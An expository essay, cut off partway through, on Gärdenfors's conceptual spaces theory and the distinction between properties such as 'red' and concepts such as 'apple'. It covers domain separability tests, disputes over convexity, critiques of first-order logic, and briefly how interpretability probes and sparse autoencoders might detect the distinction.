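# Can symbols and neural networks tell properties from concepts? The debate and its meaning for interpretability

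## What is the difference between a property and a concept?

Conceptual spaces is a theory in cognitive science about how minds or machines can represent what things are like. Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Lund University in Sweden, began developing it around 1990 and set it out at length in the book *Conceptual spaces* (2000). The theory places things in geometric spaces, where points close together stand for things that resemble each other. Gärdenfors calls "red" a property because it describes only a thing's colour, so things as different as a brick and a sunburnt nose can both be red. He calls "apple" a concept because it covers colour, shape, taste and texture together.

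Few would deny that the two words differ in this way, but it is less clear whether a system's representations show the difference. In logical notation, Red(x) and Apple(x) have the same form. In an artificial neural network, "red" and "apple" may both be patterns across the same few thousand numbers. Gärdenfors holds that neither format by itself marks the difference. He was arguing about how to model cognition, but interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network stand for, now face the same question.

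### Dimensions, domains and regions

A quality dimension is one respect in which people can compare things, such as hue, weight or pitch. Each dimension has its own geometry. Weight is a half-line that starts at zero, while hue is a circle that runs from red through yellow, green, blue and violet back to red. Some dimensions do not come from the senses. In *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, Gärdenfors (2004) counts mass as a dimension people had to learn from Newton's mechanics, since they perceive mass mainly as weight.

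Psychologists call dimensions integral if something can't have a value on one without having a value on the others. An object with a hue must also have a brightness and a saturation (the depth of the colour), and a sound with a pitch must also have a loudness. Hue and size are separable, because one can specify an object's hue without specifying its size. *From Sensations to Concepts* (Gärdenfors, 2018) defines a domain as a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all others. Hue, brightness and saturation together make up the colour domain. The distinction between properties and concepts depends on this definition, so it can be no sharper than the distinction between domains, which psychologists need experiments to draw.

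A property is a region within a single domain. "Red" is a region of the colour domain, and "hot" is a region of the temperature domain. Gärdenfors also wants the region to be convex, which means that every point between two points in the region is also in it. If two shades both count as red, any shade between them must also count as red.

One reason to expect convexity is that a simple way of classifying things produces it. Suppose people remember one best example of each colour, a prototype, and give every new shade the name of the nearest prototype. If distance is measured in a straight line, the shades nearer to the best red than to the best orange all lie on one side of a flat surface midway between the two. The same is true of red and every other colour. The red region is the set of shades on the red side of all these surfaces, and a region bounded in this way is always convex. (Mathematicians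 call the resulting division of the space a Voronoi tessellation.) Some evidence also comes from vowels. Gärdenfors cites 1961 measurements of American English in which each vowel filled a convex patch of a two-dimensional space of sound frequencies. Whether categories in general are convex is disputed.

### What "apple" has that "red" lacks

For Gärdenfors, a concept needs regions in several domains. His lecture slides, *Conceptual Spaces as a Basis for Semantic Modelling*, add a "prominence value" for each domain, which is in effect a weight, and information about how the regions in different domains go together.

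The concept "apple" covers a region in each of several domains. In colour, apples range from green through yellow to red on the hue circle, which excludes blue. In taste, they fall between sweet and sour, roughly along one edge of the tetrahedron that Henning proposed in 1916 as a map of taste, with saline, sour, sweet and bitter at its corners. In texture, they are smooth outside and crisp inside. In shape, they are roundish, with a dip at the stem. This last region has to be described in words rather than coordinates because, as the 2004 paper acknowledges, nobody has a good map of the shape domain.

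Only the combination of these regions picks out apples, because each region also includes other things. Tomatoes have much the same colours, a billiard ball is round and smooth, and lemonade tastes both sweet and sour.

The weights matter because the domains do not count equally when people judge what resembles what. Mukerjee (2009), in *Conceptual Spaces*, a set of reading notes on Gärdenfors's book, gives the usual formula for the distance between two things x and y:

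d(x, y) = √( Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² )

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the positions of the two things on dimension i, and wᵢ is that dimension's weight. Some invented numbers show what the weights do. Say that a red apple and a green apple differ by 4 in colour and by 1 in taste, while a red apple and a red tomato differ by 0 in colour and by 3 in taste. With both weights at 1, the two apples are √17, or about 4.1, apart and the apple and the tomato only 3 apart, so the red apple sits closer to the tomato than to the other apple. Cut the weight on colour to a quarter and the apples are √5, or about 2.2, apart, with the tomato still at 3. Now the apples belong together. (Psychologists often add up differences on separable dimensions instead of squaring them. The order flips in the same way.)

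Weights also shift with the situation. Mukerjee's notes describe a 1973 experiment by Labov, who showed people pictures of cup-like vessels of various widths and depths and asked what to call them. People were much more likely to call the same vessel a "bowl" when asked to imagine mashed potatoes in it, and they leaned towards "vase" when asked to imagine cut flowers. On Gärdenfors's account, the context changed how much each dimension counted.

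A concept also includes correlations between domains such as colour and taste. Without them, any permitted colour could go with any permitted taste. In real apples, colour goes with ripeness and ripeness with sweetness, so some combinations are rare. People seem to know this about the categories they use. In studies that Mukerjee cites from the book, "brown apple" leads people to expect wrinkles and "wooden spoon" leads them to expect a large spoon. For one of those studies, published in 1988, Medin and Shoben ran three experiments with subjects who included 109 students. They concluded that such phrases can't be modelled by taking the noun's meaning and changing a single feature. Changing one feature of "spoon" changes others, but "red" by itself involves no other domain that could change with it.

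Gärdenfors has since put more weight on these correlations. In *Conceptual Coherence*, Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors (2024) link a concept's coherence to how systematically its properties occur together. Their proposal borrows from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few directions along which data vary most. The more easily a few such directions can summarise a concept's attributes, the more coherent the concept seems to people. Birds are the standard example, since animals that sing also tend to have feathers, fly, lay eggs and build nests.

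Gärdenfors's use of the word "concept" varies between works. According to Mukerjee's notes on the 2000 book, Criterion P defines a natural property as a convex region of a domain. In the 2004 paper, Criterion P instead defines a "natural concept" this way, and Gärdenfors conjectures that all colour terms express natural concepts. The 2018 paper describes properties as special cases of concepts. So "concept" has a wide sense, which includes "red", and a narrow sense, which requires several domains. From here on, "concept" has the narrow sense, because the contrast between "red" and "apple" only makes sense with it.

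### Adjectives and nouns

Grammar is a rough guide to the difference. According to the slides, adjectives typically name properties and nouns typically name concepts. Gärdenfors (2014) goes further in *A semantic theory of word classes*, proposing that every content word other than a noun refers to a single domain. The slides' "typically" is safer, because the noun "redness" stays within colour, and it is hard to see which single domain the adjective "feline" would belong to.

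Children learn nouns such as "cat" and "cup" before adjectives such as "red" and "hot", even though the nouns carry far more information. The philosopher Markus Werning named this the complex-first paradox. Gärdenfors adopts Nina Poth's solution, which is based on overall similarity. Dogs resemble one another in many ways, so a child who hears "dog" a few times can link the word to a tight cluster of things. A brown shoe, a brown cow and a brown log have almost nothing in common except their colour. To learn "brown", the child must first be able to attend to colour apart from everything else, and young children are bad at that. Those under five tend to sort objects by overall similarity, while schoolchildren readily sort them by colour or size alone. In experiments by Mintz and Gleitman, two- and three-year-olds could attach a new adjective to the right quality only when it came with a full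 noun.

The order of learning fits the theory well, but it is weaker as evidence, since parents may just name objects more often than colours. Still, it suggests that picking out a single domain, such as colour, takes more than the ability to recognise apples.

### Three levels of representation

In *Symbolic, Conceptual and Subconceptual Representations*, Gärdenfors places this geometry between two older ways of modelling thought, the symbolic and the connectionist. The slides illustrate the contrast with an old puzzle in artificial intelligence, in which a robot has to decide whether block a is above block d in a stack. At the symbolic level, the robot stores the sentences "a is on b", "b is on c" and "c is on d", and chains them together with a rule. At the conceptual level, it stores the height of each block as a position on a vertical dimension and compares two positions. Gärdenfors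 estimates that the work grows with the square of the number of blocks in the symbolic version, but only in proportion to the number in the geometric one. At the connectionist, or subconceptual, level, the robot has a network of simple units that excite and inhibit one another. The network has no explicit sentences or heights, so somebody has to work out what its activity stands for.

For Gärdenfors, one system can have all three levels, and the choice between them depends on scale. The 2004 paper argues that for many purposes the symbolic level is "too coarse" and the connectionist level "too fine-grained".

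At the symbolic level, the basic unit is the first-order predicate, a symbol such as Red or Apple that is true or false of individual things. First-order logic is the standard logic for reasoning about such things with "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some". Its usual semantics assigns each predicate a set, so Red gets the set of red things and Apple gets the set of apples. "This is a red apple" becomes Red(a) ∧ Apple(a), and the order of the two halves makes no difference.

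The corresponding notion at the connectionist level is the distributed code, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many items. In a local code, each item has its own unit, so ten units can stand for ten items. Ten units that can be on or off have 1,024 possible patterns, which is one attraction of a distributed code. But you can learn little from any one unit, because a unit that is active for apples may also be active for tomatoes, fire engines and the word "orchard".

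Modern networks arrange their units in layers, and each unit's activity is a number. The list of these numbers at one layer for one input is an activation vector. If a layer has 4,000 units, we can treat its activation vector as a point in a space with 4,000 axes. Gärdenfors already describes networks this way, with each neuron's activity as a dimension. But these axes are not quality dimensions, since no single axis need correspond to hue or sweetness, and the information about colour may lie along directions that involve many units. A few such directions span a subspace, the set of all activation vectors that one can build by combining them.

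### The claim

*Symbolic, Conceptual and Subconceptual Representations* claims that "neither symbolism nor connectionism supports domain-specificity". A property such as "red" involves one domain and a concept such as "apple" involves several, so a format that does not sort its information into domains cannot record the difference. The slides criticise logic for treating all predicates "on a par". Gärdenfors makes the same point in *Lexical semantics based on conceptual spaces*, where he observes that logic has only predicates, while natural languages have nouns, adjectives, verbs and prepositions. He allows two qualifications for connectionism. Networks generally take the domain of their inputs as given, and some kinds, such as Teuvo Kohonen's self-organising maps, do arrange information along a few dimensions. But he objects that designers who build in such structure to speed up learning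 have already relied on the conceptual level.

"Supports" can be read strongly or weakly. On the strong reading, predicates and distributed codes cannot express the difference between a property and a concept at all. On the weak reading, they can, but nothing in the format requires it, so the domains must come from a logician's extra axioms, an engineer's design, or perhaps the training itself. The quoted sentence fits either reading, but the remark about designers fits the weak one better because it implies that a network can have domains once someone has put them there. The weak reading also leaves open what a network might learn from its data.

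### Tools for looking inside a network

Gärdenfors also observed that even when a network has learned to categorise its inputs correctly, people may be unable to say what it represents, and that there is no general method for finding out what the dimensions of its space mean. Interpretability researchers have since built tools for this purpose. They often use "concept" for anything a network encodes, such as redness, applehood or the language of a sentence. "Encoded variable" is a more neutral term because it doesn't prejudge whether the thing is a property or a concept.

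A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a variable from activation vectors. They might run thousands of pictures through a network, save the activation vector for each, label each picture "red" or "not red", and fit a rule that predicts the label from the vector. The rule is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each number in the vector by a coefficient, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. If the probe does well on new pictures, the vectors contain information about redness, but the network may not use it. Success with both "red" and "apple" also doesn't show that they differ in kind, because both probes output yes or no.

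A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller piece of machinery that researchers train on the activation vectors of the network under study, and its task is to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions that it learns along the way. For an activation vector h, it looks for directions dᵢ and amounts zᵢ such that

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

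where b is a fixed offset and nearly all of the amounts are zero for any one input. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction, and either penalises or directly limits the number of entries in use. Each entry is a latent, though much of the literature says "feature". Researchers then look at the inputs that make a latent active and try to say what they share. One latent might respond to red things of every sort, another to apples of every colour, and a third to red apples only. Nothing in the training objective mentions domains.

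In an intervention, the researcher changes part of an activation vector while the network is running and observes how the output changes. For example, one could show a network a picture of a red apple, replace the part of the vector that seems to carry the colour with the corresponding part from a picture of a green apple, and then ask what colour the fruit is. If the network now answers "green", the altered part played a role in producing the answer, which a probe alone could not establish. If the network still answers "round" when asked about the shape, that suggests its code for colour can change without disturbing its code for shape.

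## How can one tell whether dimensions form one domain or several?

"Red" counts as a property only if colour is a single domain, which has to be shown. The definition of integral dimensions is not enough to show this, because a patch of colour must have a size just as it must have a hue and a brightness, yet psychologists treat hue and size as separable. In practice, they test whether people can attend to one dimension while ignoring the other. The standard tests go back largely to the American psychologist Wendell Garner.

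### Three tests

Gärdenfors and Löhndorf (2013), in *What is a domain?*, describe two tests that use reaction times. For the first, speeded classification, the experimenter chooses two dimensions and two values on each. For size and hue, the four figures might be large green, small green, large yellow and small yellow. In the control condition, people see only the two green figures and sort them by size as fast as they can. In the filtering condition, they see all four figures and still sort by size. If they are slower on average than in the control condition, the changes in hue have interfered with their judgements of size, and the dimensions count as integral. If they are just as fast, they have filtered out the hue, and the dimensions count as separable.

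The differences can be small. *Discriminability effect on Garner interference* includes an experiment in which 12 people judged photographs of faces. They took 529 milliseconds to judge the expression when the identity stayed the same, and 545 when it varied. Judging the identity took them 579 milliseconds when the expression stayed the same, and 620 when it varied. So each dimension interfered with judgements of the other, but varying the expression slowed people more than twice as much as varying the identity.

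The redundancy task uses only two of the four figures, say the large green one and the small yellow one, so that hue predicts size. If people sort by size faster than in the control condition, the dimensions again count as integral. By itself this is weaker evidence, because someone who finds hue easier to see than size could get the same speedup by sorting the figures by hue, without combining the two dimensions.

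The third test, dissimilarity scaling, doesn't need a stopwatch. As Mukerjee's notes describe it, people rate how different two stimuli are, perhaps on a scale from 1 to 10, and do this for many pairs. A computer then arranges the stimuli as points in a space so that the distances match the ratings as closely as possible. What matters is which rule for measuring distance gives the better match. Suppose two stimuli differ by 3 on one dimension and by 4 on the other. The Euclidean rule measures the straight line between them:

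√(3² + 4²) = 5

The city-block rule, also known as the Manhattan rule, adds the differences, as if one had to walk along a grid of streets:

3 + 4 = 7

If the Euclidean rule fits best, the dimensions count as integral. If the city-block rule does, they count as separable.

Similarity ratings can show which rule fits better because the two rules rank some pairs differently. A second pair of stimuli that differs by 6 on one dimension and not at all on the other is further apart than the first pair by the Euclidean rule (6 against 5) but closer together by the city-block rule (6 against 7). Adding the differences, as the city-block rule does, makes sense if people notice each one separately, while the Euclidean straight line makes more sense if they see a single overall difference.

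The city-block rule also depends on having the right axes, while the Euclidean rule would work equally well with others. If we turn the axes so that one of them runs straight from the first stimulus to the second, the differences of 3 and 4 become 5 and 0. The Euclidean distance is still 5, but the city-block distance drops from 7 to 5. This fits the fact that integral dimensions can be hard to name. *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions* uses faces made by blending four photographs in different proportions. The faces vary along two dimensions, but neither matches any way in which people would ordinarily say faces differ, and each is very difficult to analyse apart from the other.

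How many domains there are also affects every distance in the space. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018), in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*, follow Gärdenfors in using the Euclidean rule within each domain and the city-block rule between domains:

d(x, y) = Σ_δ w_δ √( Σ_{i in δ} wᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² )

Here δ runs over the domains, w_δ is the weight of a domain, and wᵢ is the weight of a dimension within it. Suppose two balls differ by 3 in hue, 4 in brightness and 2 in size, and every weight is 1. If hue and brightness form one domain, colour, and size forms another, the balls are 5 + 2 = 7 apart. If all three dimensions formed a single domain, the distance would be √29, or about 5.4, and if each were a separate domain, it would be 9.

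### How well the tests work

Garner meant the tests to check one another, but they don't always agree. Algom and Fitousi (2016), in *Half a century of research on garner interference and the separability-integrality distinction*, credit Garner with the definition that psychologists generally accept, but find inconsistencies in the later studies and departures from what he intended. For example, according to *The processing of facial identity and expression is interactive*, speeded classification of faces has given conflicting results for identity and expression, depending on the task and on people's experience.

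Speeded classification can also link dimensions that seem to belong to different domains. In *Visual-auditory interaction in speeded classification*, Ben-Artzi and Marks presented people with a tone and a dot at the same time and asked them to classify either the tone's pitch or the dot's position as high or low. Each dimension interfered with the other. But a tone can have a pitch when there is no dot, so the two dimensions are separable on the verbal definition. The interference may come from an association between high notes and high places rather than from a shared domain, but if so, interference isn't enough to show that two dimensions are integral.

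Another worry is that the filtering condition has four stimuli and the control condition only two, which might slow people down whatever the dimensions are. Niv, Moran and Algom tested this and other explanations. They found that variation in the irrelevant dimension was responsible and saw no sign that the number of stimuli mattered, which supports the test. It is still unclear why variation has this effect. Fitousi (2023), in *Dimensional Interaction is Driven by Feature Integration*, attributes it to the way people tie features together from one trial to the next. If so, the slowdown partly reflects what someone saw on the previous trial, and the two dimensions need not be fused in perception.

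Even with perfect tests, the results might not divide neatly into domains. Sanborn, Heller and colleagues (2021) point out in *REFRESH* that integrality holds between pairs of dimensions and seems to come in degrees, with many pairs in the middle. A researcher therefore has to decide how much interference makes a pair integral. Even then, dimension A might interfere with B, and B with C, while A and C do not interfere with each other. A and B can't then be a domain, because B is not separable from C, and all three can't be one either, because A and C are separable.

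Separable pairs aren't all alike either. Sanborn and colleagues describe a study in which people learned to sort objects that varied in shape, size and colour, each pair of which is separable. One task required people to combine two dimensions and ignore the third, and another could be solved largely by overall resemblance. People found the first task reliably easier than the second only when they had to ignore shape.

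For some separable dimensions, distance is a poor model of similarity. People may judge a large red disc to be close to both a small red disc, which has the same colour, and a large blue disc, which has the same size, yet judge the small red and large blue discs to be very far apart. No distance measure can fit these judgements if the gap between the small red and large blue discs is greater than the sum of their distances from the large red disc. Under the city-block rule, the gap can at most equal that sum. Sanborn and colleagues report that judgements have exceeded this limit for several pairs of dimensions.

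### Children and experts

Young children tend to sort things by overall similarity, which suggests that they have fewer domains than adults. Goldstone and Barsalou, cited in Mukerjee's notes, reported that two-year-olds can easily see that two objects differ but have trouble telling whether they differ in brightness or size. Shepp concluded that young children perceive as integral some dimensions that older children and adults can separate.

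An experiment that Sanborn and colleagues describe makes it less likely that the younger children just misunderstand the task. Three-year-olds struggled to learn categories that depended on one dimension, such as size, but did as well as adults on categories they could learn from overall resemblance. Five- and eight-year-olds matched adults on both. People can also keep learning to separate dimensions in adulthood, since colour experts are better than others at treating the dimensions of colour separately, and training on hue and saturation has a similar effect.

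This has odd consequences if we apply the definitions literally. A child whose dimensions are all integral has only one domain, so "dog" is a region in that domain and therefore a property. For an expert who can fully separate hue from saturation, "red" would be a concept because it needs a region in each, since a red with too little saturation is pink or grey. Gärdenfors could avoid this by using the domains of a typical adult, but the distinction would then describe how typical adults perceive things and might not hold for everyone who uses the words.

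Conceptual spaces build concepts out of domains, but domains may also come from learning categories. The REFRESH model of Sanborn and colleagues starts with no separable dimensions. It groups stimuli into clusters and gradually learns what sort of clusters to expect. In everyday categories, the spread of the members tends to line up with dimensions such as shape and colour. Bowls, for instance, vary a lot in colour or material and less in shape. After experience with such categories, the model treats those dimensions as separable and shows the same biases as adults. This shows that a learner can start without domains and get them from experience, though it doesn't prove that children learn in the same way.

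### Shape, function and parts

Psychologists know the colour domain well, but shape, which matters more for most nouns, is much harder to describe. Gärdenfors and Löhndorf use rectangles as an easy case. If position and orientation don't matter, width and length describe a rectangle completely, so every rectangle is a point in a two-dimensional space. Squares lie on the line where width equals length, and a line is convex. For animals, they suggest building on a scheme by Marr and Nishihara, which describes a body as a set of cylinders with various lengths, widths and angles. They accept that the idea of every domain having such dimensions is still only a programme, and that the dimensions of shape may be difficult to identify.

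Geometry alone doesn't determine the dimensions of a domain such as shape. Vassallo (2025), in *Shape space as a conceptual space*, explains that a shape is what remains of an arrangement of points when its position, orientation and size are ignored. In ordinary space, N points have 3N coordinates. Removing three for position, three for orientation and one for size leaves 3N − 7. Three points therefore leave two numbers, two angles of a triangle, but four points leave five and a hundred points leave 293. The number of dimensions depends on how finely one describes the shape. People presumably use far fewer than 293, but nobody knows which ones.

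Function is no easier to analyze. A chair is a chair partly because one can sit on it, but it isn't obvious what dimensions that function would have. Gärdenfors and Löhndorf propose treating actions as patterns of forces. On this view, walking is more like jogging than jumping because the forces are more alike. An object's function might then correspond to the actions it allows, but someone would still have to show that these patterns have dimensions that are integral with one another and separable from those of shape.

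An object's parts, such as a hand's fingers or a car's engine, can also look like domains, but they are not respects in which things resemble each other. Gärdenfors and Löhndorf distinguish parts from regions by asking whether one can replace them. A car with a new engine is still a car. Orange cannot be replaced in the colour domain, because it has to lie between red and yellow, and a space without that arrangement would no longer be the colour domain. So a thing can be complicated without involving several domains. A minor chord, for example, has three notes that all belong to the domain of sound.

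### The dispute over convexity

The number of domains also matters for Gärdenfors's claim that the regions are convex. The best evidence for it comes from colour. Gerhard Jäger, a linguist, examined colour terms in languages from around the world and found that they cover convex regions with only small deviations. Igor Douven, a philosopher, found much the same when he asked people to classify vessels as bowls or vases. Bowl and vase are concepts rather than properties, but his experiment varied only the shape of the vessels. Neither study tests whether a concept that combines several domains covers a convex region of the combined space.

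José Hernández-Conde's *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* (2016) argues that the case for convexity is weaker than it looks, even within a single domain. If people classify things by the nearest prototype, the regions must be star-shaped, which is a weaker condition than convexity. A region is star-shaped if it has a central point from which a straight line to any other point in the region stays inside it. The prototype is such a point. If an object's nearest prototype is P, moving it straight towards P brings it closer to P by the full distance moved and closer to any other prototype by at most that distance, so P remains the nearest. This argument doesn't require the Euclidean rule, but it doesn't show that a straight line between any two members stays inside the region, as convexity requires.

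Convexity needs more than this, and the data may not provide it. The city-block rule (p = 1) and the Euclidean rule (p = 2) both raise each difference to a power p, add the results and take the p-th root. Hernández-Conde cites a 1972 experiment by Handel and Imai in which the best value of p for integral dimensions was 1.7. With differences of 3 and 4, that gives a distance of about 5.3. This is close to the Euclidean distance of 5, but the change in p is enough to bend the boundaries between regions so that some regions are no longer convex. Regions can also fail to be convex under the Euclidean rule if people don't treat all prototypes equally. For example, someone who has seen hundreds of dogs and only a few foxes might demand a closer match before calling an animal a fox.

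Gärdenfors replied in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces* (2019). He agrees that regions could fail to be convex in these ways, but says he never claimed that they must be convex. He treats convexity as a prediction, and argues that the possible exceptions show it has content. He also knows of no psychological data that support the unequal treatment of prototypes. This is a fair defence of convexity as a hypothesis, but it gives up the idea that prototypes alone establish it.

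They also disagree about the link between integral dimensions and the Euclidean rule. Hernández-Conde considers it circular to support either one with the other. Gärdenfors answers that psychologists use a good Euclidean fit as one criterion for deciding that dimensions are integral, so it is part of a definition, not an argument. But then the fit can't also count as a discovery about integral dimensions, unless a different test, such as speeded classification, has already identified them.

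The two also argue about swans, which are black or white and so seem to occupy two separate patches of the colour domain, which can't form a convex region. Gärdenfors says that colour doesn't determine whether a bird is a swan. If explorers found a yellow bird that was otherwise just like a swan, they would call it a swan, as they did with the black swans of Australia. This is plausible, but "apple" is supposed to include a region of colour, and people might well accept a blue apple if it was otherwise like other apples. Without an independent rule for which domains belong to a concept, one could always drop any domain in which the concept isn't convex.

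In a further dispute over the apple, Hernández-Conde objected that its outline isn't convex, because it dips at the stem. Gärdenfors rightly answers that the claim concerns the space of shapes, so any shape between two apple shapes should also be an apple shape, whatever the outline looks like. But he admits that nobody can test this directly until he specifies the shape domain.

### Correlations across domains

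Bechberger and Kühnberger raise a problem that affects only concepts. They show that a convex region can't contain correlations between domains under the city-block rule, although Gärdenfors wants concepts to include them. A point lies between two others if going through it doesn't make the journey longer. Under the Euclidean rule, the point must be on the straight line joining the other two, but under the city-block rule it can be anywhere in the rectangle that has those two at opposite corners.

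Their example is the concept "child", with age and height as separate domains. A two-year-old who is 90 centimetres tall and a twelve-year-old who is 150 centimetres tall differ by 10 years and 60 centimetres. A two-year-old who is 150 centimetres tall would differ from the first child only in height, by 60 centimetres, and from the second only in age, by 10 years. These two distances add up to the distance between the first two children, so the tall two-year-old lies between them, and any convex region that includes them must include the tall two-year-old too. The only convex regions under this rule are boxes with their sides parallel to the axes. A box allows every age in its range to go with every height in its range, so it loses the correlation between age and height.

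Bechberger and Kühnberger propose requiring only that regions be star-shaped, and build them from boxes that overlap in a common centre. This cuts off some of the unwanted corners. If the centre is a seven-year-old who is 120 centimetres tall, the region can leave out a two-year-old of 150 centimetres. But it must still include everything between the centre and a two-year-old of normal height, including a two-year-old of 120 centimetres. The region therefore captures the correlation between age and height only roughly. Bechberger and Kühnberger don't claim that people represent concepts this way, and know of no psychological data to support it.

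Gärdenfors could also keep the boxes and store the correlations elsewhere, since his definition of a concept lists them separately from the regions. But the geometry alone would then no longer represent the whole concept. Another way to avoid the problem is to use the Euclidean rule everywhere, since a narrow diagonal band can then be convex. Bechberger and Kühnberger reject this because people's judgements fit the city-block rule better when different domains are involved, and because domains would lose their main effect on distance. The second reason matters more for the contrast between "red" and "apple", since distances would then combine in the same way for colour and taste as for hue and brightness.

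### A sharp line in a chosen space

Once someone has fixed a space and divided it into domains, it is clear whether a category involves one domain or several. But there can be more than one reasonable way to set up the space. Scholz (2025), in *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World*, compares conceptual spaces to maps: researchers choose the dimensions, and they can justifiably use many different spaces to describe what the same person knows. The choice of space can also decide whether a region is convex. Gärdenfors and Löhndorf give the example of "cousin", which isn't convex in a family tree but becomes convex if one dimension is the number of generations back to a shared ancestor and the other is the number of generations forward from that ancestor.

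So the distinction between properties and concepts is sharp relative to a chosen space, but the evidence for choosing one division into domains over another comes in degrees and varies with age and training. Many cases are doubtful, especially those involving shape. The choice still isn't arbitrary, because a division into domains implies predictions about how people judge things. Putting hue and weight in the same domain, for example, implies that people can't judge a thing's weight without interference from its hue.

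## Do first-order predicates erase the difference?

In first-order logic, Red(a) and Apple(a) have the same form. A critic of this notation could mean that it does not draw the distinction between properties and concepts, that it cannot express the distinction, or that it does not explain where the distinction comes from. These are separate complaints, because logic can express the distinction even though it does not draw it.

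### Swapping the predicates

A short proof shows that logic alone does not draw the distinction. Take a valid argument:

- All apples are fruits: ∀x (Apple(x) → Fruit(x))
- a is an apple: Apple(a)
- So a is a fruit: Fruit(a)

If we swap "Apple" and "Red" wherever they occur, the premises become "all red things are fruits" and "a is red". The first premise is false, but together they still imply that a is a fruit.

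The same is true of any valid argument. Suppose a conclusion φ follows from a set of premises Γ, and let Γ* and φ* be what they become after the swap. A model is a collection of things together with a set for each predicate.

1. Take any model in which Γ* is true.
2. Build a second model with the same things, but give Red the set that Apple had and Apple the set that Red had.
3. Swapping the sets cancels out swapping the letters, so Γ is true in the second model.
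4. Since φ follows from Γ, φ is also true in the second model, and therefore φ* is true in the first.
5. So φ* is true in every model in which Γ* is true, which is what it means for φ* to follow from Γ*.

Logical consequence therefore can't show that Red is a property and Apple is a concept. But the proof doesn't depend on these two words. It works equally well for "red" and "green", or for "apple" and "prime number". Logicians want this, because the validity of an argument should depend on its form, not its subject.

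The proof also allows a theory's axioms to distinguish two predicates that logic alone does not. If a theory includes the axiom that all apples are fruits but no such axiom about red things, then within that theory Fruit(a) follows from Apple(a) but not from Red(a).

### Ravens, emeralds and induction

Gärdenfors thinks that treating all predicates equally is harmful, above all to accounts of induction, the step from observed cases to a general rule. In *Three Levels of Inductive Inference* (1992), he blames it for two famous puzzles.

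Carl Hempel's puzzle starts from the fact that "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A black raven seems to support the first sentence. By the same reasoning, a white shoe supports the second, because it is neither black nor a raven. The shoe should therefore support the first sentence too, which is puzzling because people don't study ravens by looking at shoes.

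Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and examined before a certain date, say 2050, or blue and not examined before then. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue. The evidence therefore seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, although the two disagree about every emerald first examined after 2050. We can't rule out "grue" just because its definition is complicated, since someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue and examined before the date, or green and not examined before then) would need an equally complicated definition of "green".

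Gärdenfors's solution is to allow a predicate in induction only if its region is convex. "Non-raven" fails this test. A bird slightly too small to be a raven and one slightly too large are both non-ravens, but a bird halfway between them may be a raven. "Grue" also fails. A green thing first examined in 2040 and a blue thing first examined in 2060 are both grue, but the turquoise thing halfway between them, first examined in 2050, isn't.

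This depends on the choice of space, since "grue" would be convex in a space with a dimension running from grue to bleen. In 2004 Gärdenfors claimed only that "grue" is not convex in the ordinary space, the one that fits how people judge similarity. That may explain why people don't make inductions about grue things, but it is less clear that it shows they are right not to.

Convexity does not separate properties from concepts. The concept "apple" supports induction very well, since after finding seeds in ten apples we expect seeds in the next. The property "red" supports much less, because what we learn about bricks tells us little about tomatoes. The number of domains can't be what is wrong with "grue", because although "grue" involves two (colour and time) and "green" only one, "apple" involves several. Convexity may not even be enough to pick out the good predicates, since Gärdenfors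 proposed it only as a necessary condition. *What are natural concepts?* (Gärdenfors and Douven, 2020) still calls it an open question which regions represent natural concepts, and suggests that the answer depends on which way of dividing up a similarity space would be the best design.

### Small emus and red wine

Combinations of adjectives and nouns bear more directly on the distinction. The simplest translation of "small emu" is Small(x) ∧ Emu(x). Since all emus are birds, this implies Small(x) ∧ Bird(x), which would make a small emu a small bird. But even a small emu is a large bird. "Red wine" causes similar trouble, because people might well call a shirt of the same colour purple.

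In the 2000 book, Gärdenfors proposes that the noun sets the range of comparison. Wines fill only a small part of the colour domain, and "red" picks out the part of that range that corresponds to red in the whole domain. The same goes for red hair and red soil. On this account, the noun and the adjective have different roles, and the formula Small(x) ∧ Emu(x) obscures this because swapping its two halves doesn't change its meaning.

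A logician can reply that this is just a bad translation. A better one is

Emu(x) ∧ size(x) < norm(emu)

where size(x) is the height of x and norm(k) is the typical height of things of kind k. Suppose that x is 1.3 metres tall, and that the norm is 1.7 metres for emus and 0.3 metres for birds. Then x is small for an emu but not for a bird, and the bad inference no longer goes through. The new formula is still first-order, but it works by comparing positions on a quality dimension, so Gärdenfors could fairly say that the logician has borrowed his geometry.

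Many linguists who follow the logician Richard Montague instead treat the meaning of an adjective as a function that turns one noun meaning into another. Gärdenfors objects in his slides that nothing suggests the brain represents such functions. As an example, he quotes David Lewis's 1970 definition of an adverb's meaning, a nearly unreadable stack of functions from functions to functions. His objection is reasonable against a theory of how people think, but it doesn't apply to the formula with heights.

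### What an action leaves alone

The frame problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence, is how to specify what an action changes and what it leaves the same. If a robot paints a block red, the block keeps its shape and stays in the same place. People take this for granted, but it doesn't follow from "the robot painted the block" in first-order logic. With 20 actions and 50 qualities, a programmer might have to write up to 1,000 statements about which actions affect which qualities.

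Gärdenfors blames this explosion on a failure to keep information about different domains separate. If the robot's information is sorted by domain, painting the block can change its position in the colour domain without changing its positions in the others.

This idea is sensible, but it also works in logic. If the language has names for domains and variables that range over them, one sentence can state that painting a thing leaves its position unchanged in every domain except colour. The 20 actions then need about 20 such sentences. Some will have long lists of exceptions, because people can judge two domains separately even when one event changes both. Baking an apple, for example, changes its colour, taste, texture and temperature.

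### Writing the difference down

What axioms would mark "red" as a property and "apple" as a concept? One might start with the fact that colours exclude one another:

∀x ¬(Red(x) ∧ Green(x))

(This ignores things with patches of different colours.) The axiom has to come from outside logic. Smith (2005) recounts in *Against Fantology* that the logical positivists hoped to show that "nothing can be red and green all over" was a truth of logic, but never managed to.

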